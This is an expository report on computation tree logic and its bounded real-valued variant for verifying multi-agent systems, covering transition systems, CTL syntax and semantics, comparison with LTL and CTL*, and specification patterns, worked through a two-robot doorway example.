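# Computation tree logic and its bounded, real-valued variant as specification languages for multi-agent systems

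## Systems of agents as states and transitions

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on systems with more than one possible future. A CTL formula can require that something happens in every possible future or in at least one. Engineers mainly use CTL to check hardware designs and concurrent programs, which usually have a finite, though often enormous, number of states. Bounded CTL with real-valued atoms is a variant for systems that contain neural networks. Its formulas cover a fixed number of steps, and their smallest parts are linear inequalities over numbers (such as "the altitude is above 100") rather than named yes-or-no facts.

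Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about the order of events in time as a single method for verifying both sequential and parallel programs. Clarke and Emerson (1982) introduced CTL in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, first presented at a 1981 workshop. They first used CTL to build programs. A companion paper, *Using branching time temporal logic to synthesize synchronization skeletons*, describes how to derive from a list of requirements the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes.

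A specification is a requirement precise enough that a system either meets it or fails it, such as "The two robots are never in the doorway at the same time." "The robots should share the doorway sensibly" is too vague to be a specification.

Testing and verification are two ways to find out whether a system meets a specification. Testing means running the system a number of times and observing what happens. A thousand runs without a collision are evidence about those runs and, less certainly, about runs like them. Verification covers every behaviour that a model of the system permits, including behaviours that require very unusual timing. This report is concerned with model checking, an automated form of verification, which Kouvaros describes in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* as establishing whether a model representing a system satisfies a logical formula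 that encodes the specification. The result applies to the model, so if the model has no state for a robot that breaks down halfway through the door, a proof of safety does not cover breakdowns.

### Two robots and a doorway

Suppose two robots share a doorway wide enough for one. Each robot is away from the doorway (n), waiting to go through (w) or inside it (c). One robot moves at a time. A robot that is away can start waiting, a waiting robot can go in if the other is not inside, and a robot inside can leave, after which it is away again. Both robots start away.

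Two letters describe the whole situation at any moment. For example, nw means that robot 1 is away and robot 2 is waiting. Each robot has three possible positions, which gives nine combinations. The rules never lead to cc, so eight remain.

| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn | away | away | wn, nw |
| wn | waiting | away | cn, ww |
| nw | away | waiting | ww, nc |
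| ww | waiting | waiting | cw, wc |
| cn | inside | away | nn, cw |
| nc | away | inside | nn, wc |
| cw | inside | waiting | nw |
| wc | waiting | inside | wn |

This table is a *transition system*, also called a *model* in model checking. It consists of a set of states and a relation that fixes which states can follow which. A *state* is a snapshot complete enough to determine which states can come next, regardless of what came earlier. A *transition* is one permitted step from a state to a successor, and the doorway model has 14 of them. The model is tiny because it has only two robots. Under the same rules, ten robots would give 6,144 states and twenty would give about 11.5 million.

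A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is a permitted successor of the one before. On one path from nn, robot 1 moves alone, repeating nn, wn, cn for ever. Another path starts nn, wn, ww, wc and then repeats wn, ww, wc for ever, so robot 2 goes through the doorway again and again while robot 1 waits. Every step obeys the rules. No test could settle whether this path exists, since a robot that has waited for an hour might still go in during the next minute.

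All the paths from one state together form a *computation tree*. The starting state is the root, and each node's children are the successors of its state, without end. From nn, the first five levels contain 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 nodes. The state ww appears twice on the third level because either robot may have started waiting first. The two copies have identical subtrees, since what can follow ww does not depend on how the robots got there. The tree is infinite, but its nodes are copies of only eight states, so an algorithm can work on those states without building the tree.

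The tree also shows why it matters to distinguish "on all paths" from "on some path". Both paths above pass through wn, but robot 1 goes in at the next step on the first and never goes in on the second. Whether robot 1 eventually goes in therefore depends on the path, so a claim about this at the state wn must specify whether it means all paths or some path.

Throughout, every state must have at least one successor. If the designers had let a robot enter only when the other was neither inside nor waiting, ww would have no successor, because each robot would give way to the other, and no infinite path would start there. Any requirement of the form "on all paths from here, robot 1 eventually goes in" would then be true at ww only because there are no paths to violate it. The usual repair is to let a system that has stopped stay in its last state for ever. Adding a transition from ww to itself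 creates an infinite path on which robot 1 never goes in, so the requirement is false at ww.

### Local states, global states and joint actions

The table treats the two robots as one object with eight states, but its rows came from rules about individual robots, and for larger systems nobody writes the table by hand. *Interpreted systems* are a standard way to turn a description of separate agents into a single transition system. The main reference is the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), which is mainly about what agents in such systems know. Only the part about states and actions matters here.

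At any moment each agent is in some *local state*, which contains all the information that the agent has access to. Whatever else is relevant belongs to the *environment*, which has a state of its own. It might consist of the messages in transit between computers, or the terrain under a set of sensors. With $N$ agents, a *global state* is the tuple

$$s = (s_e, s_1, \ldots, s_N),$$

where $s_e$ is the state of the environment and $s_i$ is the local state of agent $i$. These global states are the states of the transition system.

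Each agent picks its actions by a *protocol*. The protocol $P_i$ takes agent $i$'s local state and returns a non-empty set of actions that the agent may perform. The environment has a protocol $P_e$ of the same kind. The actions that all of them perform in one step form a *joint action* $(a_e, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$. Fagin and colleagues bundle the actions together because simultaneous actions can interfere with each other. If two agents pull on opposite sides of a door, nobody can work out the result from what each pull would have done by itself. A transition function $\tau$ therefore assigns to each whole joint action the change that it makes to the global state. Putting the pieces together, $s'$ is a successor of $s$ exactly when

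$$s' = \tau(a_e, a_1, \ldots, a_N)(s)$$

for some $a_e$ in $P_e(s_e)$ and some $a_i$ in $P_i(s_i)$ for each agent $i$.

In the doorway model, a robot's local state is n, w or c, and its protocol permits one action in each state: start waiting in n, go in from w, and leave from c. The environment determines whose turn it is. Fagin and colleagues model computer processes that run at unknown relative speeds in the same way, with environment actions that let a process proceed or hold it back.

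The environment also has to keep a waiting robot out of an occupied doorway. The robot cannot do this itself because its protocol depends only on its local state, which is w whether or not the other robot is inside. Its protocol must therefore permit the same action in both cases. The environment's state records where both robots are, and the environment's protocol gives the turn only to a robot that can move. Because this record duplicates the robots' local states, two letters are enough to name a global state.

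### Why the future branches

Neither robot in the doorway model has any choice about what to do, so all the branching comes from the order of turns. Faults are another common source of branching, as in the *bit-transmission problem*, an example from Fagin and colleagues. A sender has one bit to pass to a receiver over a line that can lose messages in either direction. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, and from then on sends acknowledgements for ever. Both protocols are deterministic, but in each round the environment either delivers or loses whatever is sent in each direction, so the environment has four possible actions. The initial state therefore has two successors: either the receiver has the bit, or nothing has changed and the sender will try again.

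The number of states in this system depends on how it is modelled. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, gives the environment a single state and finds six reachable global states. For each value of the bit, either the receiver has nothing yet, or it has the bit, or it has the bit and the sender has an acknowledgement. Fagin and colleagues let the environment record every action so far, so its state grows in every round and the protocol has infinitely many global states. Both models are faithful to the protocol, but only Sergot's has few enough states to list. Fagin and colleagues remark that finding a good representation is "far more of an art than a science", and a good deal of what verification can achieve in practice depends on which representation is chosen.

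The branches carry no probabilities, so the path on which the line loses every message for ever is a path like any other, however unlikely it is in practice. Fagin and colleagues can exclude such cases with an *admissibility condition*, which discards whole runs (a run is their term for one complete evolution of the system over time). One such condition discards every run on which a message that the sender keeps sending never arrives. A plain transition system has no admissibility condition, so the doorway model defined above still includes the path on which robot 1 waits for ever.

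### When a neural network chooses the actions

An engineer wrote the protocols in the examples so far. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which a trained neural network computes the protocol. The basic system, later extended to several neural agents, has one agent and an environment whose state is a list of $m$ real numbers, such as positions and speeds. The agent has no memory, so the environment's state is the state of the whole system.

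The two parts form a loop. The environment is in some state $s$. The network reads $s$ and computes an action $prot(s)$. The environment then moves to one of the states in a set $t_E(s, prot(s))$, the network reads the new state, and the cycle starts again. This gives a transition system with the successor relation

$$(s, s') \in T \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s' \in t_E(s, prot(s)).$$

The network always computes the same action in the same state, so here too the branching comes entirely from the environment. The branching represents whatever the agent can neither control nor fully observe. Akintunde and colleagues use a frozen lake as their running example, in which an agent crosses a grid of nine icy tiles and tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Because the ice is slippery, the agent may move in its chosen direction or in either perpendicular direction. An agent on the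 middle tile that chooses to go right can end up on the tile to the right, above or below.

Akintunde and colleagues require an upper limit $b$, the *branching factor*, on the number of successors that the environment allows from any state and action. On the lake $b$ is 3, so a tree of depth five has at most $3^5 = 243$ nodes on its lowest level, which is manageable for one initial state. But with real-valued states the set of initial states can be infinite (an aircraft might start at any altitude in some range), and then there are infinitely many trees to check and the states can't be listed as they were in the doorway table.

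What makes these systems tractable at all is the kind of network. A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, which gives a number $z$. In a ReLU network (the name is short for *rectified linear unit*) every node except those in the last layer then outputs $\max(0, z)$, while the last layer outputs $z$ itself. So each of these inner nodes is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is just weighted sums of weighted sums, and these collapse into a single linear function plus a constant. When the input moves far enough for some node to switch, another function of the same form takes over. A function built this way is *piecewise-linear*. The little network

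$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1),$$

for example, has two inner nodes and three pieces: $y$ is 0 when $x$ is negative, equals $x$ between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. A network with $h$ inner nodes has at most $2^h$ on-off patterns, so the number of pieces is always finite, though it may be astronomically large.

Akintunde and colleagues assume that the environment's transition function is also piecewise-linear. Each possible step of the loop, network and environment together, is then a piecewise-linear function from one state to the next. This assumption does not restrict the lake example, because the lake has only finitely many tiles and actions, but it can be restrictive for a physical system. Equations of motion that contain a sine, or a product of two state variables, have to be replaced with a piecewise-linear approximation, and any proof then applies to the approximation.

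## The syntax and semantics of CTL

A CTL formula is true or false at each state of a transition system. The smallest formulas are *atoms*, which name properties of a state. Six atoms are enough for the doorway model. The atoms n1, w1 and c1 mean that robot 1 is away, waiting or inside, and n2, w2 and c2 mean the same for robot 2. A model for CTL therefore needs states, transitions and a *labelling*, which specifies which atoms are true at each state. At cw, for example, c1 and w2 are true and the other four atoms are false.

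### Building formulas

CTL uses the ordinary logical connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if ... then). It adds four *temporal operators*, which describe positions along one path: X (at the next state), F (at some time), G (always) and U (until). It also adds two *path quantifiers*, A (on all paths from the current state) and E (on at least one such path).

CTL has a strict rule for combining them. Every temporal operator stands directly behind a path quantifier, and every path quantifier stands directly in front of a temporal operator, so only eight pairs occur. The grammar is

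$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\land\varphi \mid \mathrm{EX}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{AX}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{EF}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{AF}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{EG}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{AG}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{E}[\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\varphi] \mid \mathrm{A}[\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\varphi]$$

where $p$ is any atom and each $\varphi$ on the right is any formula already built. The grammar omits ∨ and → because they are abbreviations: "p or q" is ¬(¬p ∧ ¬q), and "if p then q" is ¬(p ∧ ¬q).

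Because CTL pairs each temporal operator with a path quantifier, every claim about the future must specify whether it concerns all paths or some path. The example of state wn showed why this is necessary. Even "p holds next" is ambiguous when a state has several successors, as Clouston explains in *CTL*, a set of lecture slides.

AG EF n1 is a CTL formula, but AG F n1 is not, because its F has no quantifier. A(F c1 ∧ F c2) is not a CTL formula either, because a single A applies to two temporal operators joined by "and".

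### When a formula is true at a state

The notation $s \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at state $s$. An atom is true at $s$ if the labelling makes it true there, $\neg\varphi$ is true at $s$ if $\varphi$ is false there, and $\varphi \land \psi$ is true at $s$ if both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are. For the eight temporal pairs, let $\pi = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ range over the paths with $s_0 = s$.

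| Formula | True at $s$ exactly when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{EX}\,\varphi$ | $\exists\pi:\ s_1 \models \varphi$ | φ is true at some successor |
| $\mathrm{AX}\,\varphi$ | $\forall\pi:\ s_1 \models \varphi$ | φ is true at every successor |
| $\mathrm{EF}\,\varphi$ | $\exists\pi\ \exists i \ge 0:\ s_i \models \varphi$ | some path reaches a state where φ is true |
| $\mathrm{AF}\,\varphi$ | $\forall\pi\ \exists i \ge 0:\ s_i \models \varphi$ | every path reaches a state where φ is true |
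| $\mathrm{EG}\,\varphi$ | $\exists\pi\ \forall i \ge 0:\ s_i \models \varphi$ | φ is true all along some path |
| $\mathrm{AG}\,\varphi$ | $\forall\pi\ \forall i \ge 0:\ s_i \models \varphi$ | φ is true all along every path |
| $\mathrm{E}[\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi]$ | $\exists\pi\ \exists i \ge 0:\ s_i \models \psi$ and $s_j \models \varphi$ for all $j < i$ | some path reaches ψ, and φ is true at every state before that |
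| $\mathrm{A}[\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi]$ | $\forall\pi\ \exists i \ge 0:\ s_i \models \psi$ and $s_j \models \varphi$ for all $j < i$ | every path reaches ψ, and φ is true at every state before that |

In the doorway model, EX c1 is true at wn because c1 is true at the successor cn, but AX c1 is false there because c1 is false at another successor, ww. EF c1 is true at the initial state nn, as the path nn, wn, cn shows. AF c1 is false at nn because robot 1 never enters the doorway on the path that starts at nn and then repeats wn, ww, wc forever, and one such path is enough to refute a formula that begins with A. The same path makes EG ¬c1 true at nn.

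AG ¬(c1 ∧ c2) is true at nn because no reachable state has both robots inside. E[n1 U c2] is true there because on the path nn, nw, nc, robot 2 enters while robot 1 is still away. A[w1 U (c1 ∨ c2)] is true at wn. From there the model moves either to cn, or to ww and then to cw or wc, so a robot is inside within two steps and robot 1 is waiting until then.

In all these clauses the index $i$ starts at 0, so the present state counts as part of the future. EF c1 is therefore true at cn, even if robot 1 is about to leave, and AG φ can only be true at a state where φ is already true. If ψ is true now, φ U ψ is true whatever the value of φ. The formula EX EF c1 requires that robot 1 is inside at some strictly later moment. "Until" is also stronger than in everyday speech because ψ has to come true eventually, so a robot that waits forever does not satisfy "waits until it is inside".

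A system as a whole satisfies a formula when the formula is true at every initial state.

### Dualities and expansion laws

The eight pairs overlap a good deal. In what follows, p and q may be any CTL formulas, and ≡ means that two formulas have the same truth value at every state of every model. Three laws exchange A for E:

$$\mathrm{AX}\,p \equiv \neg\mathrm{EX}\,\neg p, \qquad \mathrm{AG}\,p \equiv \neg\mathrm{EF}\,\neg p, \qquad \mathrm{AF}\,p \equiv \neg\mathrm{EG}\,\neg p.$$

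By the middle law, p is always true on every path exactly when no path reaches a state where p is false. We can therefore prove that the robots never meet in the doorway by searching for a path to a state where they do and finding none. By the last law, p is inevitable exactly when there is no path on which p stays false for ever.

The law for "until" is longer because A[p U q] can fail in two ways. Either some path never reaches q, or some path comes to a state where p and q are both false before it has reached q:

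$$\mathrm{A}[p\,\mathrm{U}\,q] \equiv \neg\big(\mathrm{EG}\,\neg q \ \lor\ \mathrm{E}[\neg q\,\mathrm{U}\,(\neg p \land \neg q)]\big).$$

At wn, A[w1 U c1] fails in the first way, because there is a path on which robot 1 waits forever. A[w1 U c2] fails there in the second way, because robot 1 can go in, and so stop waiting, before robot 2 has been inside.

Since EF p is the same as E[true U p], these laws reduce every CTL formula to one built with EX, EG, EU, ¬, ∧ and the constant "true". A program that can evaluate EX, EG and EU can therefore evaluate all of CTL. EX, EU and AU also suffice, because AF p is A[true U p] and EG p is ¬AF ¬p. However, neither X nor U can be dropped. *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) notes that no branching-time language without an explicit X can express AX p, and that F with path quantifiers cannot replace E[p U q].

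Another group of laws, the *expansion laws*, splits each operator into a condition on the present state and a condition on its successors:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EF}\,p &\equiv p \lor \mathrm{EX}\,\mathrm{EF}\,p & \qquad \mathrm{AF}\,p &\equiv p \lor \mathrm{AX}\,\mathrm{AF}\,p\\
\mathrm{EG}\,p &\equiv p \land \mathrm{EX}\,\mathrm{EG}\,p & \qquad \mathrm{AG}\,p &\equiv p \land \mathrm{AX}\,\mathrm{AG}\,p\\
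\mathrm{E}[p\,\mathrm{U}\,q] &\equiv q \lor (p \land \mathrm{EX}\,\mathrm{E}[p\,\mathrm{U}\,q]) & \qquad \mathrm{A}[p\,\mathrm{U}\,q] &\equiv q \lor (p \land \mathrm{AX}\,\mathrm{A}[p\,\mathrm{U}\,q])
\end{aligned}$$

For instance, we can use the law for AF to show that somebody must eventually go through the doorway, without listing any paths. Let p be c1 ∨ c2. Then AF p is true at cn, nc, cw and wc, because p is true there. It is therefore true at ww, whose only successors are cw and wc, and then at wn and nw, since it is true at all their successors. Finally, it is true at nn, whose successors are wn and nw.

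The equation given by an expansion law can have more than one solution, so the law does not fully define its operator. For example, if p is false everywhere, then EF p is also false everywhere, but the set of all states also solves the equation for EF because every state has a successor in that set. EF p is the smallest solution of its equation, and EG p is the largest solution of its own. The standard algorithm for finite models depends on this fact.

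### What nesting does

When one quantified operator stands inside another, the inner quantifier makes a fresh choice of path. That choice starts from the state that the outer operator has reached, and the path chosen earlier no longer binds it. Consider

$$\mathrm{EG}(\neg\mathrm{c1} \land \mathrm{EF}\,\mathrm{c1})$$

at nn. The outer EG asks for a path on which two things are true at every state: robot 1 is not inside, and robot 1 could still get inside. The path that repeats wn, ww, wc qualifies. Robot 1 never goes in, but at each state some other continuation leads it through the door (directly from wn or ww, and by way of wn from wc).

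Removing the inner E gives E G(¬c1 ∧ F c1), which is not a CTL formula and is also a contradiction. F now applies to the same path as G, but robot 1 cannot stay out forever and also be inside at some time on that path.

Small changes to the quantifiers can greatly alter a formula's meaning. AG EF n1 means that from every reachable state, robot 1 can get back to being away. AG AF n1 means that from every reachable state, robot 1 will eventually be away on every path. The doorway model violates this because robot 1 can wait for ever. AF AG n1 is stronger in that every path must reach a state after which robot 1 stays away on all continuations.

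### CTL and linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which grew out of Pnueli's 1977 proposal, has the same four temporal operators but no path quantifiers. An LTL formula is true or false of a single path, and its operators combine freely. For example, GF p means that p is true infinitely often, and FG p means that p is true from some point on. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all paths from its initial states do. Emerson and Halpern therefore compare the two logics by treating an LTL formula α as Aα, "α is true of all paths from here".

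An LTL checker can establish simple claims that some path has a property by refuting an LTL formula. For example, EF p is true at a state exactly when G ¬p fails there. Randour's lecture slides on model checking, *Computation tree logic*, point out that this method fails for properties that combine both quantifiers, such as AG EF p. The LTL formula GF p is too strong a substitute because it requires every path to keep returning to p, not just to keep p reachable.

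Let p be n1 ∧ n2, so that AG EF p means "from every reachable state, the robots can get back to a state where both are away". This is true at nn. The longest way back starts at ww and passes through cw, nw and nc. GF p is false, again because of the path on which robot 1 waits forever.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF p. To see this, we can delete the two transitions into nn, from cn and nc, so that a robot inside stays there until the other starts waiting. Every state still has a successor, and every path in the smaller model is also a path in the original, so any LTL formula that was true on all paths from nn remains true on all of them. But AG EF p changes from true to false at nn, because the system can never return to nn once robot 1 has started waiting. Emerson and Halpern use this argument on a two-state model to show that EF p has no LTL equivalent.

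Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, describes a system that can suffer a fault and can always recover from it, though one of its behaviours stays in the fault state forever. A designer who wants to know whether the repair mechanism exists, rather than whether it will be used, needs a formula with E nested inside A.

The failure in the other direction concerns FG p, "eventually always p". Take a machine with an original part that may break once, after which a mechanic fits a replacement that never breaks. Let p mean that the machine is working:

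$$\underset{p}{\overset{\circlearrowright}{s_0}} \ \longrightarrow\ \underset{\neg p}{s_1} \ \longrightarrow\ \underset{p}{\overset{\circlearrowright}{s_2}}$$

On one path from $s_0$, the original part lasts forever and p is always true. On all the others, the machine spends some time in $s_0$, passes through $s_1$ once and then stays in $s_2$. On every path p is true from some point on, so the system satisfies FG p.

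The nearest CTL formula is AF AG p, which is false at $s_0$. AG p is false there because the part could break at the next step, so the path that stays in $s_0$ forever never reaches a state where AG p is true, even though p is true at every state on it. AF AG p requires every path to reach a state from which no breakdown is possible, whereas FG p only requires that no path contain infinitely many breakdowns. AF AG p implies FG p, but the converse fails for this machine.

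Emerson and Halpern prove that no CTL formula expresses "p is true infinitely often on some path". They construct two infinite series of models, $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ and $N_1, N_2, \ldots$. Some path from the start of $M_i$ visits p infinitely often, but every path from the start of $N_i$ visits p at most $i$ times. They then prove, by induction on the length of formulas, that every CTL formula of length $i$ or less has the same truth value at the two starting states. A CTL formula for the property would have some length $k$ and would have to be true at the start of $M_k$ and false at the start of $N_k$, which contradicts this result. CTL cannot express "on all paths, eventually always ¬p" either, because that is the negation of the first property, and the negation of a CTL formula is also a CTL formula.

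Neither CTL nor LTL can express everything the other can. The CTL formula AF AG p has no LTL equivalent, according to *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022). The LTL formula F(p ∧ X p), which says that p is eventually true at two consecutive steps, has no CTL equivalent.

### CTL*

CTL\* (pronounced "CTL star") removes the pairing rule, so a path quantifier may precede any combination of temporal operators. For example, A FG p and E G(p ∧ F q) are both CTL\* formulas. Every CTL formula is also a CTL\* formula, and an LTL formula α becomes Aα. CTL\* is strictly more expressive than CTL and LTL together, because neither can express the conjunction of A FG p and AG EF q. Replacing p with "true" in an LTL version would give an LTL formula for AG EF q, and replacing q with "true" in a CTL version would give a CTL formula for A FG p, but neither formula exists.

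Much of the extra power comes from putting temporal operators directly inside one another. Merely allowing "and", "or" and "not" between a quantifier and its temporal operators adds convenience but no expressive power. The requirement that both robots go in at some time on a single path, E(F c1 ∧ F c2), breaks the pairing rule, but one of the robots must go in first, so CTL can express it as

$$\mathrm{EF}(\mathrm{c1} \land \mathrm{EF}\,\mathrm{c2}) \ \lor\ \mathrm{EF}(\mathrm{c2} \land \mathrm{EF}\,\mathrm{c1}).$$

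The CTL formulas are longer because adding conditions increases the number of orders that must be written out. According to *Satisfiability Games for Branching-Time Logics* (2013), for some families of properties, formula length grows linearly in this relaxed language, called CTL⁺, but must grow exponentially in CTL.

### The dispute over branching time

The question of whether specifications should describe paths or trees is older than model checking. Vardi traces it to a 1958 letter from Saul Kripke to the philosopher Arthur Prior (*The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, slides from a 2025 conference talk). Kripke suggested that the possible futures of an undetermined world form a tree rather than a line.

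Among computer scientists, the argument began with Leslie Lamport. He attended a seminar on Pnueli's logic around 1978, convinced that it was abstract nonsense, and noticed how much "always" and "eventually" confused people. The title of the resulting paper, *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’* (1980), refers to the difference between the two views. Along a single path, "p is true at some time" and "p is not never true" mean the same thing. In a tree, the first becomes AF p, while the second becomes ¬AG ¬p, which is equivalent to the weaker EF p.

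Lamport concluded that linear time was the better choice for concurrent programs, for two reasons that Emerson and Halpern report. The first was that LTL, unlike his branching logic, can express *fairness*, the assumption that a process which is infinitely often able to act eventually does so. The path on which robot 1 waits forever is unfair, since robot 1 could go in on every visit to wn and ww. The second was that proofs often rely on the principle that p is either eventually true or always false, and the branching version, AF p ∨ AG ¬p, is not generally valid. With c1 for p, it is false at nn, where robot 1 may go in but need not.

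Emerson and Halpern accept Lamport's theorems but reject the conclusion he drew from them, because he compared only two particular logics and a richer branching logic such as CTL\* easily expresses fairness. They also regard AF p ∨ AG ¬p as a mistranslation of the principle, which concerns each path separately and so should be written A(F p ∨ G ¬p), a formula that is always true. They concede that linear time is generally adequate for verifying existing programs, where people mostly want to know what is true of all executions.

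Emerson and Halpern also argue for branching time on the grounds that some requirements say several outcomes must remain possible. In one example, several processes each wait for characters from a keyboard. It should be possible for a process to wait for ever because nobody types anything, and also possible for it to receive a character and start work on it. A linear formula can require that each path does one or the other, but a degenerate program in which a character always arrives also satisfies that formula. Such requirements matter most when a tool builds a program from its specification, since nothing else will rule out the degenerate solution. They also consider it a serious defect that linear-time logic cannot express the negation of its own requirements, "p does not hold along some execution".

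The other argument for CTL was that it is faster to check. In Vardi's summary, the time to check a formula of length $n$ on a model of size $m$ grows as $mn$ for CTL and as $m\,2^{O(n)}$ for LTL. The exponential factor is often manageable, because it depends on the length of the formula, and people write short formulas about large models. *Modalities for Model Checking* (Emerson and Lei, 1985) showed that adding path quantifiers to a linear logic makes checking essentially no slower, so CTL\* is practical wherever LTL is.

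Defenders of linear time, such as Vardi, reply that efficient checking is little use if engineers can't write the formulas. They find CTL unintuitive, and nested quantifiers such as those in AF AG p partly support this view. They also object that branching-time specifications make it hard to verify a large system one component at a time and are poorly suited to simulation. A simulator produces one path at a time, which an engineer can check against an LTL formula, but no single run, however long, can refute a CTL formula such as EF p.

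CTL dominated industrial use around 2000, but the hardware industry then moved toward linear time. Four companies proposed languages for a common standard, including IBM's branching-time Sugar and Intel's linear-time ForSpec. By Vardi's account, the resulting standard, PSL, was essentially LTL with regular expressions and features for hardware clocks, plus a branching-time extension to acknowledge Sugar. Vardi worked on ForSpec and is not a neutral source, but he also reports that Edmund Clarke, a co-inventor of CTL, wrote in a July 2009 email that he no longer wished to be considered a proponent of branching time.

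The standard reflects what chip designers found convenient to write and does not affect the expressiveness results. The argument from deleted transitions applies to any language whose requirements all have the form "every path does such and such", including one with regular expressions. One still needs an E inside an A to require that an agent can always get back to a safe state, whether or not it ever does.

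## Writing safety, reachability and response requirements in CTL

Most requirements follow a few patterns. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields including hardware protocols, avionics and databases. About 80% of them required that something is always true, that something never happens, or that one thing always follows another. More than half of the sample came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students, but the same patterns were also the most common in specifications by other people.

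The table gives five patterns, with an example of each from the doorway model.

| Requirement | Formula | Doorway example | Value at nn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: nothing bad ever happens | AG ¬bad | AG ¬(c1 ∧ c2) | true |
| Possible reachability: some path reaches the goal | EF goal | EF c1 | true |
| Guaranteed reachability: every path reaches the goal | AF goal | AF c1 | false |
| Response: service follows every request | AG(request → AF served) | AG(w1 → AF c1) | false |
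| Recoverability: a way home always exists | AG EF home | AG EF(n1 ∧ n2) | true |

### Counterexamples and witnesses

A counterexample to a safety formula is a finite path from an initial state to a bad state. Nothing that happens after the bad state can undo the violation. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) describes an early model checker that prints such a path when a formula AG p is false. No single path can show that such a formula is true, as AG ¬(c1 ∧ c2) is in the doorway model.

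A finite path to the goal shows that EF goal is true and is called a *witness*. For example, the path nn, wn, cn is a witness for EF c1. If EF goal is false, no reachable state is a goal state, so a model checker has no informative path to print.

AF goal is a *liveness* property. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, by Owicki and Lamport, defines this as an assertion that execution eventually reaches some desirable state. Only an infinite path can refute it, because after any finite stretch the goal might still lie ahead. In a finite model, though, an infinite path must revisit some state. So if any path avoids the goal forever, there is also one that does so with a finite opening followed by a loop, and a model checker can print both parts. One counterexample to AF c1 is the loop nn, nw, nc, nn, on which robot 2 goes in and out while robot 1 never starts waiting.

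That loop is hardly a fault in the system, since robot 1 may have no reason to go through the door. The response pattern deals with this by making the guarantee conditional on a request. It was the most common pattern in the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, with 245 of the 555 specifications, against 26 for the plain requirement that something must happen. In AG(w1 → AF c1), the outer AG covers every reachable state, and wherever robot 1 is waiting, every path from there must lead to a state where it is inside. A counterexample is a path to a request followed by a loop without service. The doorway model has one, the path on which robot 1 waits for ever:

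$$\mathrm{nn} \to \mathrm{wn} \to \mathrm{ww} \to \mathrm{wc} \to \mathrm{wn} \to \mathrm{ww} \to \mathrm{wc} \to \cdots$$

The weaker formula AG(w1 → EF c1) is true. Robot 1 is waiting in three reachable states, wn, ww and wc. It can go in at the next step from wn or ww, and from wc once robot 2 has left.

One answer can satisfy a response formula for several requests. If a client sends five requests and the server then answers once, "request → AF served" holds for all five. The formula also permits service without a request. Dwyer and colleagues point out that matching requests to services one-to-one requires additional constraints.

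A counterexample to the recoverability formula AG EF home consists of a path to some state and a proof that no path from that state leads home. In the version of the doorway model without the two transitions into nn, the path is nn, wn. The proof is that every transition from one of the seven states other than nn leads to another of those seven, so the system can never return to nn, which no single path could establish. Recoverability and EF goal both fall outside the templates of Dwyer and colleagues, which all express requirements on all paths.

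### Fairness assumptions

Model-checking tools by default include paths on which robot 2 takes every turn while robot 1 waits, although an engineer might object that no real scheduler would do this. The manual for the model checker NuSMV warns that when several processes could take the next step, there is no guarantee that a given one will ever run.

To exclude such paths, the user adds a *fairness assumption*. Clarke and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which RWTH Aachen's lecture slides call unconditional, weak and strong fairness. The table shows how each kind applies to two paths in the doorway model, one on which robot 1 waits forever and the loop nn, nw, nc, on which robot 1 never starts waiting.

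| Assumption about each robot | Robot 1 waits for ever | Robot 1 never starts waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional: it moves infinitely often | excluded | excluded |
| Weak: it moves infinitely often, or is infinitely often unable to move | allowed | excluded |
| Strong: if it is infinitely often able to move, it moves infinitely often | excluded | excluded |
| Strong, but only for the move into the doorway | excluded | allowed |

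Weak fairness allows the first path, which should be excluded, because robot 1 cannot move whenever the system reaches wc. It excludes the harmless second path because robot 1 could start waiting at any moment and never does. The assumption in the last row fits the requirement. It lets robot 1 stay away, but if the door is free infinitely often while robot 1 waits, robot 1 must go in infinitely often.

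An LTL formula can state a requirement under a fairness assumption, as in "if this path is fair, then it satisfies φ". RWTH Aachen's *Fairness in CTL Model checking* notes that the CTL counterpart, A(fair → φ), breaks the pairing rule. Adding more quantifiers changes the meaning. The CTL formula AG AF c1 means that robot 1 is inside infinitely often on every path, so (AG AF c1) → AG(w1 → AF c1) means "if *all* paths are fair to robot 1, then robot 1 always gets in". This is true in the doorway model merely because some paths are unfair, so it doesn't show whether robot 1 always gets in on the fair ones.

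No CTL formula expresses "every path on which p is true infinitely often reaches q". If one did, replacing q with "false" would give a CTL formula meaning that p is true only finitely often on every path, which Emerson and Halpern's result rules out.

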